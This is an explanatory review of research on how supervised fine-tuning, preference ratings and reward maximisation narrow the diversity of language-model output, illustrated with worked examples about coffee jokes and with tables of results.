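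Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, followed the same process one token at a time. A model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. In their example, four possible next tokens have probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and the training text contains the third. With a step size of one, a training step raises that token's logit by 0.8 and lowers the others by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, which changes the probabilities to about 26, 22, 43 and 9 per cent. Further steps keep raising the third token's probability, and nothing in the loss stops the increase before it reaches 100 per cent.

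All the alternatives lose probability, whether sensible or not. Training on "I like coffee" makes "tea" less likely after "I like", although "I like tea" is just as good a sentence. Li and colleagues argue that this does less harm in pretraining because the dataset is so large that "I like tea" will also appear and raise the probability of "tea" again. A fine-tuning dataset of a few thousand curated answers may never include it.

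### How much SFT narrows real models

A large dataset can still contain a narrow range of answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied two versions of Olmo 3. The developers trained the reasoning version on about 2.3 million SFT answers, all written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The ordinary chat version started from the resulting weights, then went through SFT on another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three generations of GPT models. This second round restored a median of 40 per cent of the lost diversity. At that stage, the chat version's output was 38 per cent less diverse than the base model's, compared with 62 per cent less for the reasoning version. This suggests that the breadth of the answers matters more than their number. However, the second dataset also differed in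 content, and retraining a narrowed model may itself restore some diversity.

*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, which supplied the ten jokes about séances and atoms, tested six models before and after SFT on Alpaca, a popular instruction dataset. It used Self-BLEU, which measures how many runs of words the answers to one prompt share, on a scale from 0 to 100. A higher score means that the answers are more alike. For a 12-billion-weight Mistral base model, Self-BLEU rose from 12.7 to 44.5 on short prompts and from 11.4 to 22.5 on story continuations. A language model acting as judge also rated the answers higher after SFT, with quality rising from 3.8 to 4.2 out of 5 on the short prompts and from 3.9 to 4.8 on the stories. The other five models showed the same pattern, except for Qwen-3-8B on stories. That model had already had post-training, and its output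 included attempts at step-by-step reasoning even before the new SFT.

The rise in quality makes the loss of diversity harder to interpret, since some of a base model's variety consists of bad answers. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by putting five worked examples in the base model's prompt so that it would answer questions. SFT then raised Self-BLEU only from 26.4 to 28.9, and the mean distance between the answers' embeddings fell only from 0.142 to 0.139. The worked examples may have narrowed the base model a little. The answers used for training also came from several models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, so broader data could explain part of the difference from the Alpaca result. Either way, ordinary SFT can narrow a model a great deal or hardly at all.

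### Chat templates

SFT examples resemble one another in layout as well as content. Developers put each one inside a chat template, a set of special markers around the turns. If the narrow set of answers appears only after those markers in training, the markers may become a cue for a narrow range of answers.

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, tested this by giving five chat models the same instructions with the full template and with no template at all. They sampled ten answers to each of 512 prompts in six tasks, including question answering and story completion, and 1,024 answers in each of three open-ended tasks, such as making up a news item. The table gives the mean distance between answers for one of the story tasks:

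| Model | Full template | Bare instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after SFT only | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Across all nine tasks, the bare instruction gave more diverse answers in 41 of 45 comparisons. The Tülu 3 row is the most useful because that model had no preference training, so the effect doesn't depend on RLHF. On the news task, one model's templated headlines were overwhelmingly about science, while its headlines from the bare instruction also covered sport, health and politics.

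Yun and colleagues then varied the template's markers. Replacing them with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", raised diversity a little, but neither change matched the bare instruction. The template lowered the entropy of the model's token choices early in the answer, which suggests that the model settles on a direction within its first few words. Raising the temperature increased diversity less with the template than without it. Asking a small Llama model to be creative raised its diversity on the story task in the table only from 0.20 to 0.23, compared with 0.38 for the bare instruction.

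These results fit Janus's finding that the collapse eased when the prompt looked like a Python session. At least some of the base model's variety remains in the weights after SFT and comes back when the prompt looks less like a chat.

The diversity that returns without the template may not be useful, however, because a chat model may partly go back to continuing text instead of answering. When Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Llama model with the template and then tested it without one, its score for following instructions fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and its maths score from 0.39 to 0.24. Leaving the template out of training too worked better. A model trained on the same data, formatted as plain instructions, was more diverse than the templated one on eight of nine tasks, did slightly better at maths and followed instructions about as well, though it did worse at code. This was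 one small model, so it is too early to blame the template for much of the sameness in commercial chatbots. But the training answers were the same in both cases, so their narrowness can't be the whole explanation.

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, suggests that the setting also matters because people mostly ask assistants to explain things, and explanatory text is full of headings and lists whoever writes it. Mahapatra compared four base models with their tuned versions and found no statistically significant difference in how far their style departed from human text. This is weak evidence that SFT doesn't make style less human, because even a thirteenfold rise in the average overuse of stylistic features in one of the four pairs wasn't statistically significant.

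### Changing the loss

If the loss takes probability from every alternative, one remedy is to make it take less from some of them. Li and colleagues proposed a replacement called GEM, for game-theoretic entropy maximisation. For a single token, the loss is

$$-\log f(y)+\sum_{v} q(v)\,\log f(v),\qquad q(v)\propto f(v)^{1/\beta}$$

Here *f*(*v*) is the model's probability for token *v*, and *y* is the token in the example answer. The distribution *q* is a sharpened copy of *f* that the software holds fixed while it computes each update. The number β lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty. At a β of 1, the updates are the same as in ordinary SFT. With a smaller β, the example's token gains more of its probability from the model's most likely tokens and less from the rare ones. In the four-token example, with β at 0.7, the fourth token's logit falls by 0.06 instead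 of 0.1, and the first token's by 0.46 instead of 0.4. As β approaches zero, only the most likely token loses probability, and only until the example's token overtakes it.

Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 61,000 examples with each loss. The average entropy of the next-token choice was 0.42 after ordinary SFT and 0.76 with GEM. Single answers were about equally good. In a chat test scored by a reward model, they beat GPT-4's answers 24.5 per cent of the time with ordinary SFT and 24.9 per cent with GEM. GEM helped more when the software could choose among many attempts. With the best of 32 answers, the win rates were 47.3 and 50.4 per cent. On programming problems, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts worked was 75.5 per cent with ordinary SFT and 82.5 per cent with GEM. Li and colleagues also tried the more obvious fix of adding an entropy bonus to the ordinary loss,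 but this made nonsensical tokens more likely too, and stray fragments of code and foreign words appeared in the answers.

*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* proves that GEM is equivalent to ordinary SFT on a model whose temperature is set to β during training. When the model later runs at a temperature of 1, its probabilities are flatter than those fitted to the data. The proof also shows that if training on the two coffee jokes continued until the loss could fall no further, a GEM model would produce only those two jokes, like one trained with ordinary SFT. GEM works because real training stops earlier, when the model can still produce some of the other eight.

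The same paper proposes another loss, TOFU, which gives more weight to tokens that the model predicts badly, so that training emphasises rare patterns in the data. For the Mistral model on short prompts, Self-BLEU was 44.5 with the ordinary loss, 27.7 with GEM and 21.2 with TOFU. Quality fell slightly, from 4.2 with the ordinary loss to 4.1 with GEM and 4.0 with TOFU. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) encourages diversity only at tokens where the model has room to explore. This slightly improved results after later reinforcement learning on maths, by 2.06 points for one model and 1.20 for another.

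### Training on many people's answers

These methods all assume that ordinary SFT makes models too uniform. Skobelev, Fithian and Han challenged that assumption in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (September 2026). They define diversity relative to a target, such as the population whose answers the model should imitate. They measure it with the collision probability *C*, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, which they calculate by summing the squared probabilities of the possible answers. The collision ratio *R* is the model's collision probability divided by the target's. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and one below 1 means it is too varied. If people told the ten coffee jokes equally often, *C* would be 0.1 for people. If a model told only two of them, equally often, its *C* would be 0.5 and *R* would be 5.

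To see which way training pushes this ratio, imagine repeating it many times on fresh samples from the target. For any one token choice, the average ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=1+\frac{\text{variance}+\lVert b\rVert^2+2\,p\cdot b}{C(p)}$$

The variance is how much the trained models' probabilities differ from run to run. The vector *p* holds the target's probabilities, and *b* holds the average error in the models' probabilities. Both the variance and the squared error raise the ratio, which means less varied answers. The last term is positive when the models give too much probability to answers that are common in the target, and negative when they give too little. If it is negative enough, the models' answers are too varied.

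Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. Maximum likelihood training lowers this divergence, so a model that gets close enough to its target must also have about the same diversity. For long texts the bound is too loose to be useful in practice, so the argument depends mainly on the experiments.

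In the first, they trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities, and found errors in both directions. The second used three large opinion surveys: the World Values Survey and two from the United States, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies. The researchers gave four chat models from the Gemma and Qwen families a demographic description and a survey question, and asked them to reply with the letter of one answer. Before fine-tuning, three of the models were too uniform on every survey, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, had ratios close to 1. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples of real people's answers, all four were within 10 per cent of the human level on all three surveys.

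Smaller datasets sometimes worsened results. On the General Social Survey, Qwen3.5-2B's score worsened from a nearly perfect 0.99 to 2.22 before it recovered. So a small set of examples can narrow a model even when they come from a varied population, which supports the critics' worry about small curated datasets.

The third experiment used programs that people had written for coding contests. It compared the programs' structure, because two long programs almost never match exactly. The two Gemma models started at 1.04 and 1.64, and both ended at 0.97. The two Qwen models started out too varied, at 0.74 and 0.84, and ended at 0.92 and 1.00. The Qwen figures are less reliable because only programs with valid syntax counted, and before fine-tuning these made up 13.5 per cent of one model's output.

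None of the four models has more than four billion weights, and a survey answer is a single letter, so these results are weak evidence about prose. They do show that SFT with the ordinary loss can make a chat model's answers more varied as well as less. Unlike in normal practice, the models were trained on many different people's answers to each survey question, in roughly the proportions people give them. The same loss applied to millions of answers from two chat models would pull a model towards the diversity of those two. Narrowing therefore comes from the loss and the data together, and a developer with enough varied answers could avoid much of it.

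Collecting those answers for every prompt is impossible, so the variety would have to carry over to new prompts. Skobelev and colleagues tested on new respondents but not on new questions. Jo tested on new questions, using a 1-billion-weight Llama model trained on the percentage of people who gave each answer instead of on one person's answer. On unseen multiple-choice questions about politics and society, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. On open questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books, the improvement was smaller, and the average distance on unseen questions was still 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. The *Family Feud* model also lost its creative abilities, so variety learned from survey answers may not carry over to stories.

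## Preference ratings and reward models: which text scores well

The critics' second premise is that raters give higher scores to familiar text, which nobody asked them to favour, as well as to text with the qualities the developer specified in advance.

### What developers ask for

Developers decide what counts as a good answer before anyone rates one. Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's contractors to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Anthropic's researchers chose nearly the same list, and others have borrowed it. Jiang and colleagues, for example, gave AI judges a rubric based on Anthropic's. It had one question for each quality, such as "Does the response help the user achieve their goal?", and none about originality or style.

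A second rubric in the same study covers only overall quality. In a worked example from its instructions, a user asks for a pun about cats and a model replies "I'm feline good about this!" The pun gets five out of five for offering "highly relevant, accurate, and comprehensive information". Jiang and colleagues wrote this rubric for research, not to train a chatbot, but the example shows how poorly criteria for factual answers suit a joke.

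If a list of rating criteria omits originality, raters aren't told to penalise it, but whether they reward it depends on their own taste. A rater who finds a fresh pun more helpful than a stale one can still score it higher.

The developers' lists also resemble what people say they want. PRISM is a public dataset from late 2023, in which people first said how much various qualities of an AI's answers mattered to them and then rated answers from 21 models. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed the data of 1,396 participants. On a scale of importance from 0 to 100, the participants' average ratings were 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factual accuracy, 87 for fluency, 81 for safety and 70 for creativity.

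Lambert argues on Interconnects that pooled preferences suppress quirks. The argument follows from how a reward model adds up votes and doesn't depend on the criteria. Suppose three raters compare four jokes about coffee. Three of the jokes are odd, and each is a different rater's favourite. All three raters rank the fourth joke, the one about the mugging, second. Each rater is indifferent between the other two odd jokes.

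The mugging joke beats each odd joke by two votes to one, and any two odd jokes tie. The Bradley-Terry formula fits these votes exactly if the mugging joke's reward is 0.69 higher than the others'. The reward model therefore scores the mugging joke highest, even though it is the only joke that no rater likes best. It wins because every rater finds it acceptable, not because they particularly like familiar jokes, and a different joke would win if everyone ranked that one second. Pooling the raters' votes therefore favours broadly acceptable text, which may often be familiar.

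Lambert suspects that pay adds to the effect. Good writing often takes longer to read, and companies often pay raters by the item, so raters earn nothing extra for the time a rich or complicated answer takes. Lambert gives no data for this. Lambert also reports that many people on the team preparing an Olmo release preferred models that scored lower on AlpacaEval and LMArena, two popular rankings based on preferences between answers.

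### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, gave typicality bias its name and derived it from four findings in psychology:

- People tend to like something more once they have come across it before (the mere-exposure effect).
- Things that come to mind easily seem more likely (the availability heuristic).
- Text that is easy to process seems truer and better (processing fluency).
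- People examine information less critically when it fits what they already believe (schema congruity).

The psychologists behind these findings weren't studying people who rate chatbot answers, so the findings make the hypothesis plausible without testing it.

To make it testable, Zhang and colleagues split the reward into parts:

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\,\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

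The term *r*_true measures how well answer *y* does the task set by prompt *x*. The next term measures typicality by the probability that a base model gives the answer, on the assumption that a model trained to predict huge amounts of text assigns high probability to typical text. The strength of the bias is α, and ε is noise that is the same for every answer to a prompt.

If α is zero, raters care only about the task. If it is positive, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher reward. Suppose a base model gives the mugging joke a probability of 8 per cent and an equally funny joke 1 per cent. With α at 0.5, the mugging joke's reward is higher by 0.5 × log 8, or about 1.04, so under the Bradley-Terry formula raters will choose it 74 per cent of the time. Reward maximisation would increase the mugging joke's advantage by an amount that depends on α and the weight of the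 KL penalty.

#### The HelpSteer test

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They used correctness to measure how well an answer did its task, and helpfulness as the reward. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

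The more typical answer tended to get the higher rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The effect is moderate. When two answers differ in typicality by one standard deviation, the fitted formula gives the more typical one about a 59 per cent chance of the higher rating, instead of 50. The estimates were 0.46 and 0.49 when the researchers used all 28,283 pairs, including those with unequal correctness, and adjusted for the difference.

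They looked for the same pattern in four more preference datasets, using five base models and 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 51.6 to 61.7 per cent of pairs, depending on the dataset and the model. This evidence is weaker because most of these datasets have no separate correctness rating to adjust for, and because the preferences in one of them, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4 rather than people.

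#### What α may be measuring

The HelpSteer result shows that raters preferred typical text among equally correct answers, but such answers can still differ in quality. One accurate explanation of compound interest may be clear and another clumsy. A rater will probably call the clear one more helpful, and a base model will probably assign it a higher probability, because most published prose is fairly fluent. The regression would count the rater's preference for clarity as typicality bias. The problem is worse for jokes, since a correctness rating is almost no guide to whether a joke is good.

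Zhang and colleagues assumed that each step up in typicality raises an answer's chances by the same factor. However, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), reviewing earlier research in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, note that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the probability range, and that improbable text is often defective. Raters who rejected garbled answers but had no preference among the sound ones would still produce a positive α. But for typicality bias to favour the mugging joke over a fresher one, raters must prefer the familiar among competently written jokes.

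Some of α may also reflect a preference for longer answers, because the regression had no term for length. Raters often favour longer answers, and the average log-probability per token, which the regression used, can rise with length because later words have more context to help predict them.

Using the average log-probability per token creates another difficulty, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to an α of only 0.0057 on the total. The bias in people's choices is still real, but putting 0.57 into the formula would greatly overestimate how much a trained model should narrow.

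A more convincing test would adjust for length and compare pairs of stories or jokes that careful readers had judged equally good in everything except familiarity. Until someone runs one, the HelpSteer result is good evidence that typical text scores higher, but weaker evidence that it scores higher because it is typical.

#### AI judges

Many developers now use AI ratings, and earlier studies cited by Nik Khah and Bahreini found that AI judges have the same bias. They give more credit than people do to text the judges find easy to predict. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether post-training causes this. They took two families of models with 7 billion weights, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and had the base model and each later version choose between pairs of very short stories by the other family. They adjusted for length and showed each pair in both orders.

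When asked which of two stories was better, no trained judge picked the more predictable one even one percentage point more often than its base model did. The study used only ten story prompts, so the true increase could be up to about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. The OLMo-2 base model already slightly preferred predictable stories, so in that family the preference seems to come mostly from pretraining.

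Nik Khah and Bahreini checked whether each AI judge preferred a story to the same words in random order when asked which was more creative. Both base models passed. Every trained judge failed, and one chose the scrambled version 87 per cent of the time. They all passed when asked which text was better. These are small models, and larger ones may do better, but a developer who hoped to reward originality by asking an AI judge for "creative" text would first need to check that the judge preferred stories to scrambled words.

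### When raters disagree

A reward model gives each answer one score, whoever is reading it. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer joke A to joke B. This could be because everyone finds the jokes nearly equal and leans slightly towards A, or because 60 per cent love A and hate B while the other 40 per cent feel the reverse. The votes are the same in both cases, so the reward model learns the same small difference in score. But in the second case, a chatbot that always told A would disappoint 40 per cent of users.

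Most preference datasets have too few ratings for each answer to distinguish these cases. HelpSteer3, a recent one, has three. If 60 per cent of people prefer A, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will pick B about 35 per cent of the time. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, a 2026 study of creative text, concludes that when agreement is near chance, a majority vote is "a fragile artifact of the specific annotator sample".

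Jiang and colleagues collected far more ratings for each answer. They chose 50 prompts from Infinity-Chat, their collection of open-ended prompts, and picked 15 varied answers to each. They then had 25 people rate each answer from 1 to 5, for a total of 18,750 ratings. For another 500 pairs of answers, 25 people said which they preferred and how strongly. The study had 2,296 participants, nearly three-quarters of them from the United States or the United Kingdom.

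The raters often disagreed. For some pairs, the votes were spread almost evenly from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. The researchers had deliberately chosen answers that differed, so people would probably disagree less about two ordinary replies from the same chatbot.

#### How well reward models track people

Next, Jiang and colleagues compared the average human mark for each answer with scores from six leading reward models and from two AI judges, each using two rubrics. They also compared it with the probability that each of 56 language models assigned to the answer. They measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Across all 750 answers, the average correlation was 0.33 for the reward models, 0.31 for the AI judges and 0.36 for the language models' probabilities.

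They report that agreement dropped where people's tastes diverged. Whether it did depends on how one picks out the disputed answers:

| Answers | Reward models | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 120 with the most evenly spread marks | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 60 with the most evenly spread marks | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 30 with the most evenly spread marks | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| 120 with the most raters outside the largest group | 0.36 | 0.34 |
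| 60 with the most raters outside the largest group | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 30 with the most raters outside the largest group | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The upper half of the table measures disagreement by the entropy of the marks, and there the reward models' scores bear no relation to human opinion on the most disputed answers. The lower half uses the share of raters who didn't give the most common mark, and the reward models' decline disappears. Part of the decline in the upper half may also be a statistical effect. If raters spread their marks evenly from 1 to 5, the average is always close to 3, so there is little variation for a reward model to predict. The same effect may also contribute to another of the paper's findings, that agreement falls among answers with similar average marks.

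So these data are weak evidence that reward models do especially badly on disputed answers, but better evidence that they follow people's tastes only loosely on open-ended prompts in general. The tests on pairs are the fairest, because reward models learn from pairs and their scores can be compared only between answers to the same prompt. On the 500 pairs, the scores of five of the six reward models had correlations between 0.05 and 0.25 with people's preferences. The sixth, from the Tülu 3 project, reached 0.40. Plain probability did better than those five reward models for all 56 language models, with correlations from 0.31 to 0.46.

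This result is relevant to typicality bias because people preferred probable text on the kind of prompt where mode collapse would matter. But the language models were mostly chat models, so "probable" here partly means written like a chatbot, and better answers may again have been more probable. The result also complicates the critics' argument, because a bias in people affects a chatbot only if the reward model learns it, and most of these reward models matched people's choices less well than probability alone did.

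#### Whose taste counts

Some of the disagreement between readers follows a pattern. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) used readers' judgements of creative writing to estimate how much weight each reader gave to different features of a text, then divided the readers into two groups by those weights alone. Most general readers fell into one group and most literary critics and experts into the other, while literature students were spread across both. The readers came from five datasets, so differences between the datasets may explain part of the split. If the split is real, a reward model trained mostly on general readers' judgements will learn their taste and treat the experts' differing judgements as noise.

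*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. The distribution had more than one peak for 37.6 per cent of answers whose human helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, and for 63.2 per cent of answers whose ratings were split between low and high. The model therefore detects some disagreement, but it also predicts more than one peak for many answers on which people nearly agree. A developer training a policy to maximise this reward would still need to turn each distribution into a single number.

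Another option is to learn each user's taste separately, but the PRISM data suggest that this is difficult. Chen and colleagues found that people differ consistently in what they reward, especially in how much weight they give to length. But the typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate those weights well. Information about the individual improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of everyone's pooled preferences improved them by 1.11. Pooling loses real differences between people, but a developer couldn't have recovered them from this little data.

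### Length, formatting and literary tricks

Raters also reward features they weren't asked about. Chen and colleagues measured twelve features of 29,347 answers in PRISM. Seven were meant to approximate the qualities in the survey, such as creativity and factual accuracy. The other five, including length, formatting and the language of refusals, had no counterpart in the survey. Among answers to the same prompt, these five were at least as strongly associated with ratings as the first seven.

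Longer answers may have scored higher in PRISM because they contained more of what people wanted, rather than because people were rewarding length itself. The typical answer was only 57 words, so a few more could easily have been useful. But participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more, which suggests that people noticed length and reacted to it.

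Several studies cited by Chen and colleagues found that reward models and AI judges also prefer longer text. In the short-story experiment, post-training made the judges more sensitive to length but barely changed their preference for predictable text. The 2026 study of creative text also found that its AI judges strongly favoured work by reasoning models. Most of the judges were too old to have learned this preference from reasoning models' output, and *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* suggests that they may have responded to surface features such as sentence length.

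Small biases like these can have a large effect on training. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) compared three AI judges' scores for answers from 32 models. The judges ranked the models sensibly overall, with base models at the bottom, but were unreliable on individual answers. Good and excellent answers had scores so close that a minor bias could reverse their order. Training rewards individual answers, so a policy trained on these scores would learn the judges' biases along with their standards of quality.

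A preference for long answers or headings rewards the same layout whatever the subject, so it could make answers to different prompts more alike, even though it doesn't make any particular text banal. A chatbot that gives every answer an introduction, four bullet points and a summary may have learned that layout because it had a small advantage in thousands of comparisons.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* offers an explanation of literary style that differs from typicality bias. It discusses stories by DeepSeek's R1 and an experimental OpenAI model, which are full of striking but often empty images, such as a woman's shadow coiled under the kitchen table like a snake made of smoke. The essayist Nostalgebraist calls such an image an "eyeball kick", a term borrowed from Allen Ginsberg. According to the post, raters with little training are impressed for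 the half-second before they notice that a phrase is meaningless, and a model trained to please them learns a few easy tricks that produce this effect.

This explanation is conjecture, and the blog only presumes that RLHF shaped the two models. But it fits some chatbot fiction better than typicality bias does. A base model trained on ordinary prose would assign a low probability to a shadow uncoiling from under a table, so raters who preferred probable text should mark that sentence down. If raters instead reward easy tricks, the sentence can be surprising the first time and become banal because the model writes another like it in every paragraph. Typicality bias might explain the plain, cheerful emails, and easy tricks might explain the overwrought stories, since a rater working quickly could fall for both.

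### Whether the raters are right

Defenders of preference training can argue that familiar text scores well because it is usually better. A clear explanation in a conventional order is easier to use than an original one, for example when a reader wants to know how to descale a kettle. The HelpSteer test doesn't rule this out. Lambert accepts much of this argument in Interconnects, finding good writing "legitimately worse" for most of the tasks he uses AI for, although he dislikes the usual chatbot style.

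The same reply applies to fiction and jokes. If most readers enjoy a rhyme or a vivid image, critics need a reason to overrule them. Astral Codex Ten doubts that people with refined taste get more pleasure from art than everyone else, and points out that toddlers love songs their parents can't bear. If pleasure is the standard, a reward model that has learned ordinary readers' taste works as intended.

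Even if every rating is accurate, the ratings can't measure variety, because a rater compares two answers to one prompt and never sees what the chatbot told anyone else. Someone who hears the mugging joke for the first time may reasonably prefer it, and so may the next thousand raters. The reward *r*(*x*, *y*) can't measure variety either, because it depends only on the prompt and a single answer. Replacing the raters with novelists might produce a better joke, but its score would still be the same the hundredth time the chatbot told it.

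## Reward maximisation: why the optimum concentrates on few answers

The critics' third premise is that reward maximisation concentrates a model's probability on the highest-scoring answers. This can be checked partly by mathematics, because the training objective has an exact solution. Anyone who knows the scores and the reference model can calculate the policy that training aims for, though real training may not reach it.

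### The best possible policy

The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Writing out the divergence puts everything inside one average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Now take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by exp(*r*/β), and divide by the total, *Z*(*x*), so that the results add up to one:

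$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Taking logarithms shows that *r* + β log π_ref equals β log π* + β log *Z*(*x*). Substituting this into the average turns the objective into

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the policy, and the first reaches its maximum, zero, only when the policy equals π*. The optimal policy is therefore π*. DPO is derived from this solution and has the same target.

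*Z*(*x*) is impossible to compute for a real model, because it adds up every possible answer. But it cancels when one compares two answers, A and B:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}+\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}$$

Training therefore multiplies the reference model's odds of one answer over another by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the first answer's reward minus the second's.

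If the reference model gives three coffee jokes probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and all three have the same reward, the last term is zero for every pair. The best policy then keeps those probabilities whatever β is, so maximisation alone doesn't narrow the range of jokes.

Now suppose the rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. These differences are so small that, under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would choose the first joke over the second only 52.5 per cent of the time, and over the third 55 per cent of the time. The table shows the best policy for several values of β. The last column gives the effective number of jokes, which is the exponential of the entropy.

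| β | First joke | Second joke | Third joke | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 53% | 29% | 18% | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 17% | 4% | 1.9 |
| 0.05 | 92% | 7.5% | 0.7% | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 99.997% | 0.003% | under 0.000001% | 1.0 |

At a β of 0.05, the policy produces the first joke 12 times as often as the second, although raters only slightly prefer it. According to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, developers of RLHF and DPO models typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. So in this range the optimum does concentrate on few answers, as long as the scores differ at all.

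Maximisation makes the model repetitive, but what it repeats depends on the scores, and it doesn't have to be the familiar joke. If the rewards were reversed, to 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the best policy at a β of 0.05 would tell the third joke 80 per cent of the time, though the reference model told it least often. At that β, the third joke's reward needs to be only 0.046 higher than the first's for the two to be told equally often.

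### Typicality bias as an exponent

Zhang and colleagues supply the link from repetition to familiar text. When they put their reward, with its typicality term of weight α, into the formula for the best policy, that term merged with the reference probability:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

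If α is zero, γ is 1 and nothing changes. If α is positive, γ is greater than 1, which favours the answers that were already likely. Suppose the three jokes are equally funny and α is twice β, so that γ is 3. Cubing 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and rescaling gives 78, 17 and 5 per cent. The policy narrows towards the joke that was most likely under the reference model, even though the true rewards are equal.

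Zhang and colleagues call the typicality bias a tiebreaker because it matters most when answers have similar true rewards. On a maths problem, the difference in true reward between right and wrong answers is large and usually outweighs the bias. A thousand decent jokes may have almost the same true reward, so typicality determines which ones score highest.

An exponent of γ has the same effect as a temperature of 1/γ, except that it applies to whole answers. A user can't simply reverse it by raising the temperature, because software applies temperature to one token at a time. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained Mistral model for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative. At the normal temperature, two sample stories both featured a Dr Amelia and her ailing father. At a temperature of 1.4, one story had a Dr Amari and her sister, and the other began with Dr Amelia again but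 broke down into fragments of code.

The measured α of 0.57 can't go into this formula directly because it is a per-token figure. If it did, with β at 0.1, γ would be 6.7 and the three jokes would get 97, 3 and 0.2 per cent. The equivalent α for a 100-token answer is 0.0057, so γ is 1.057 and the jokes get 51, 30 and 19 per cent.

The effect on long answers may be somewhere in between. One 100-token answer can be a billion times as probable as another, whereas the most likely of these jokes is only 2.5 times as probable as the least likely. An exponent of 1.057 would raise that billionfold advantage to about three billion. Nobody has measured the exponent directly in a trained chat model's answers, so the formula gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

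The derivation also assumes that the reference model in the KL penalty is the same base model that measures typicality, but in practice the reference is usually the SFT model. The policy would then combine the SFT model's probabilities with the base model's raised to the power α/β, so a joke that SFT had made rare would not necessarily recover just because it is common on the web.

### From a majority to near-unanimity

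The same formula determines what happens when raters disagree. Suppose 60 per cent of them prefer joke A to joke B. The reward model that fits these votes gives A a lead of log(60/40), or about 0.41. Dividing by β and taking the exponential raises the odds of 1.5 to the power 1/β. If the reference model is indifferent between the two jokes, the policy's split is as follows:

| β | Joke A | Joke B |
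|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

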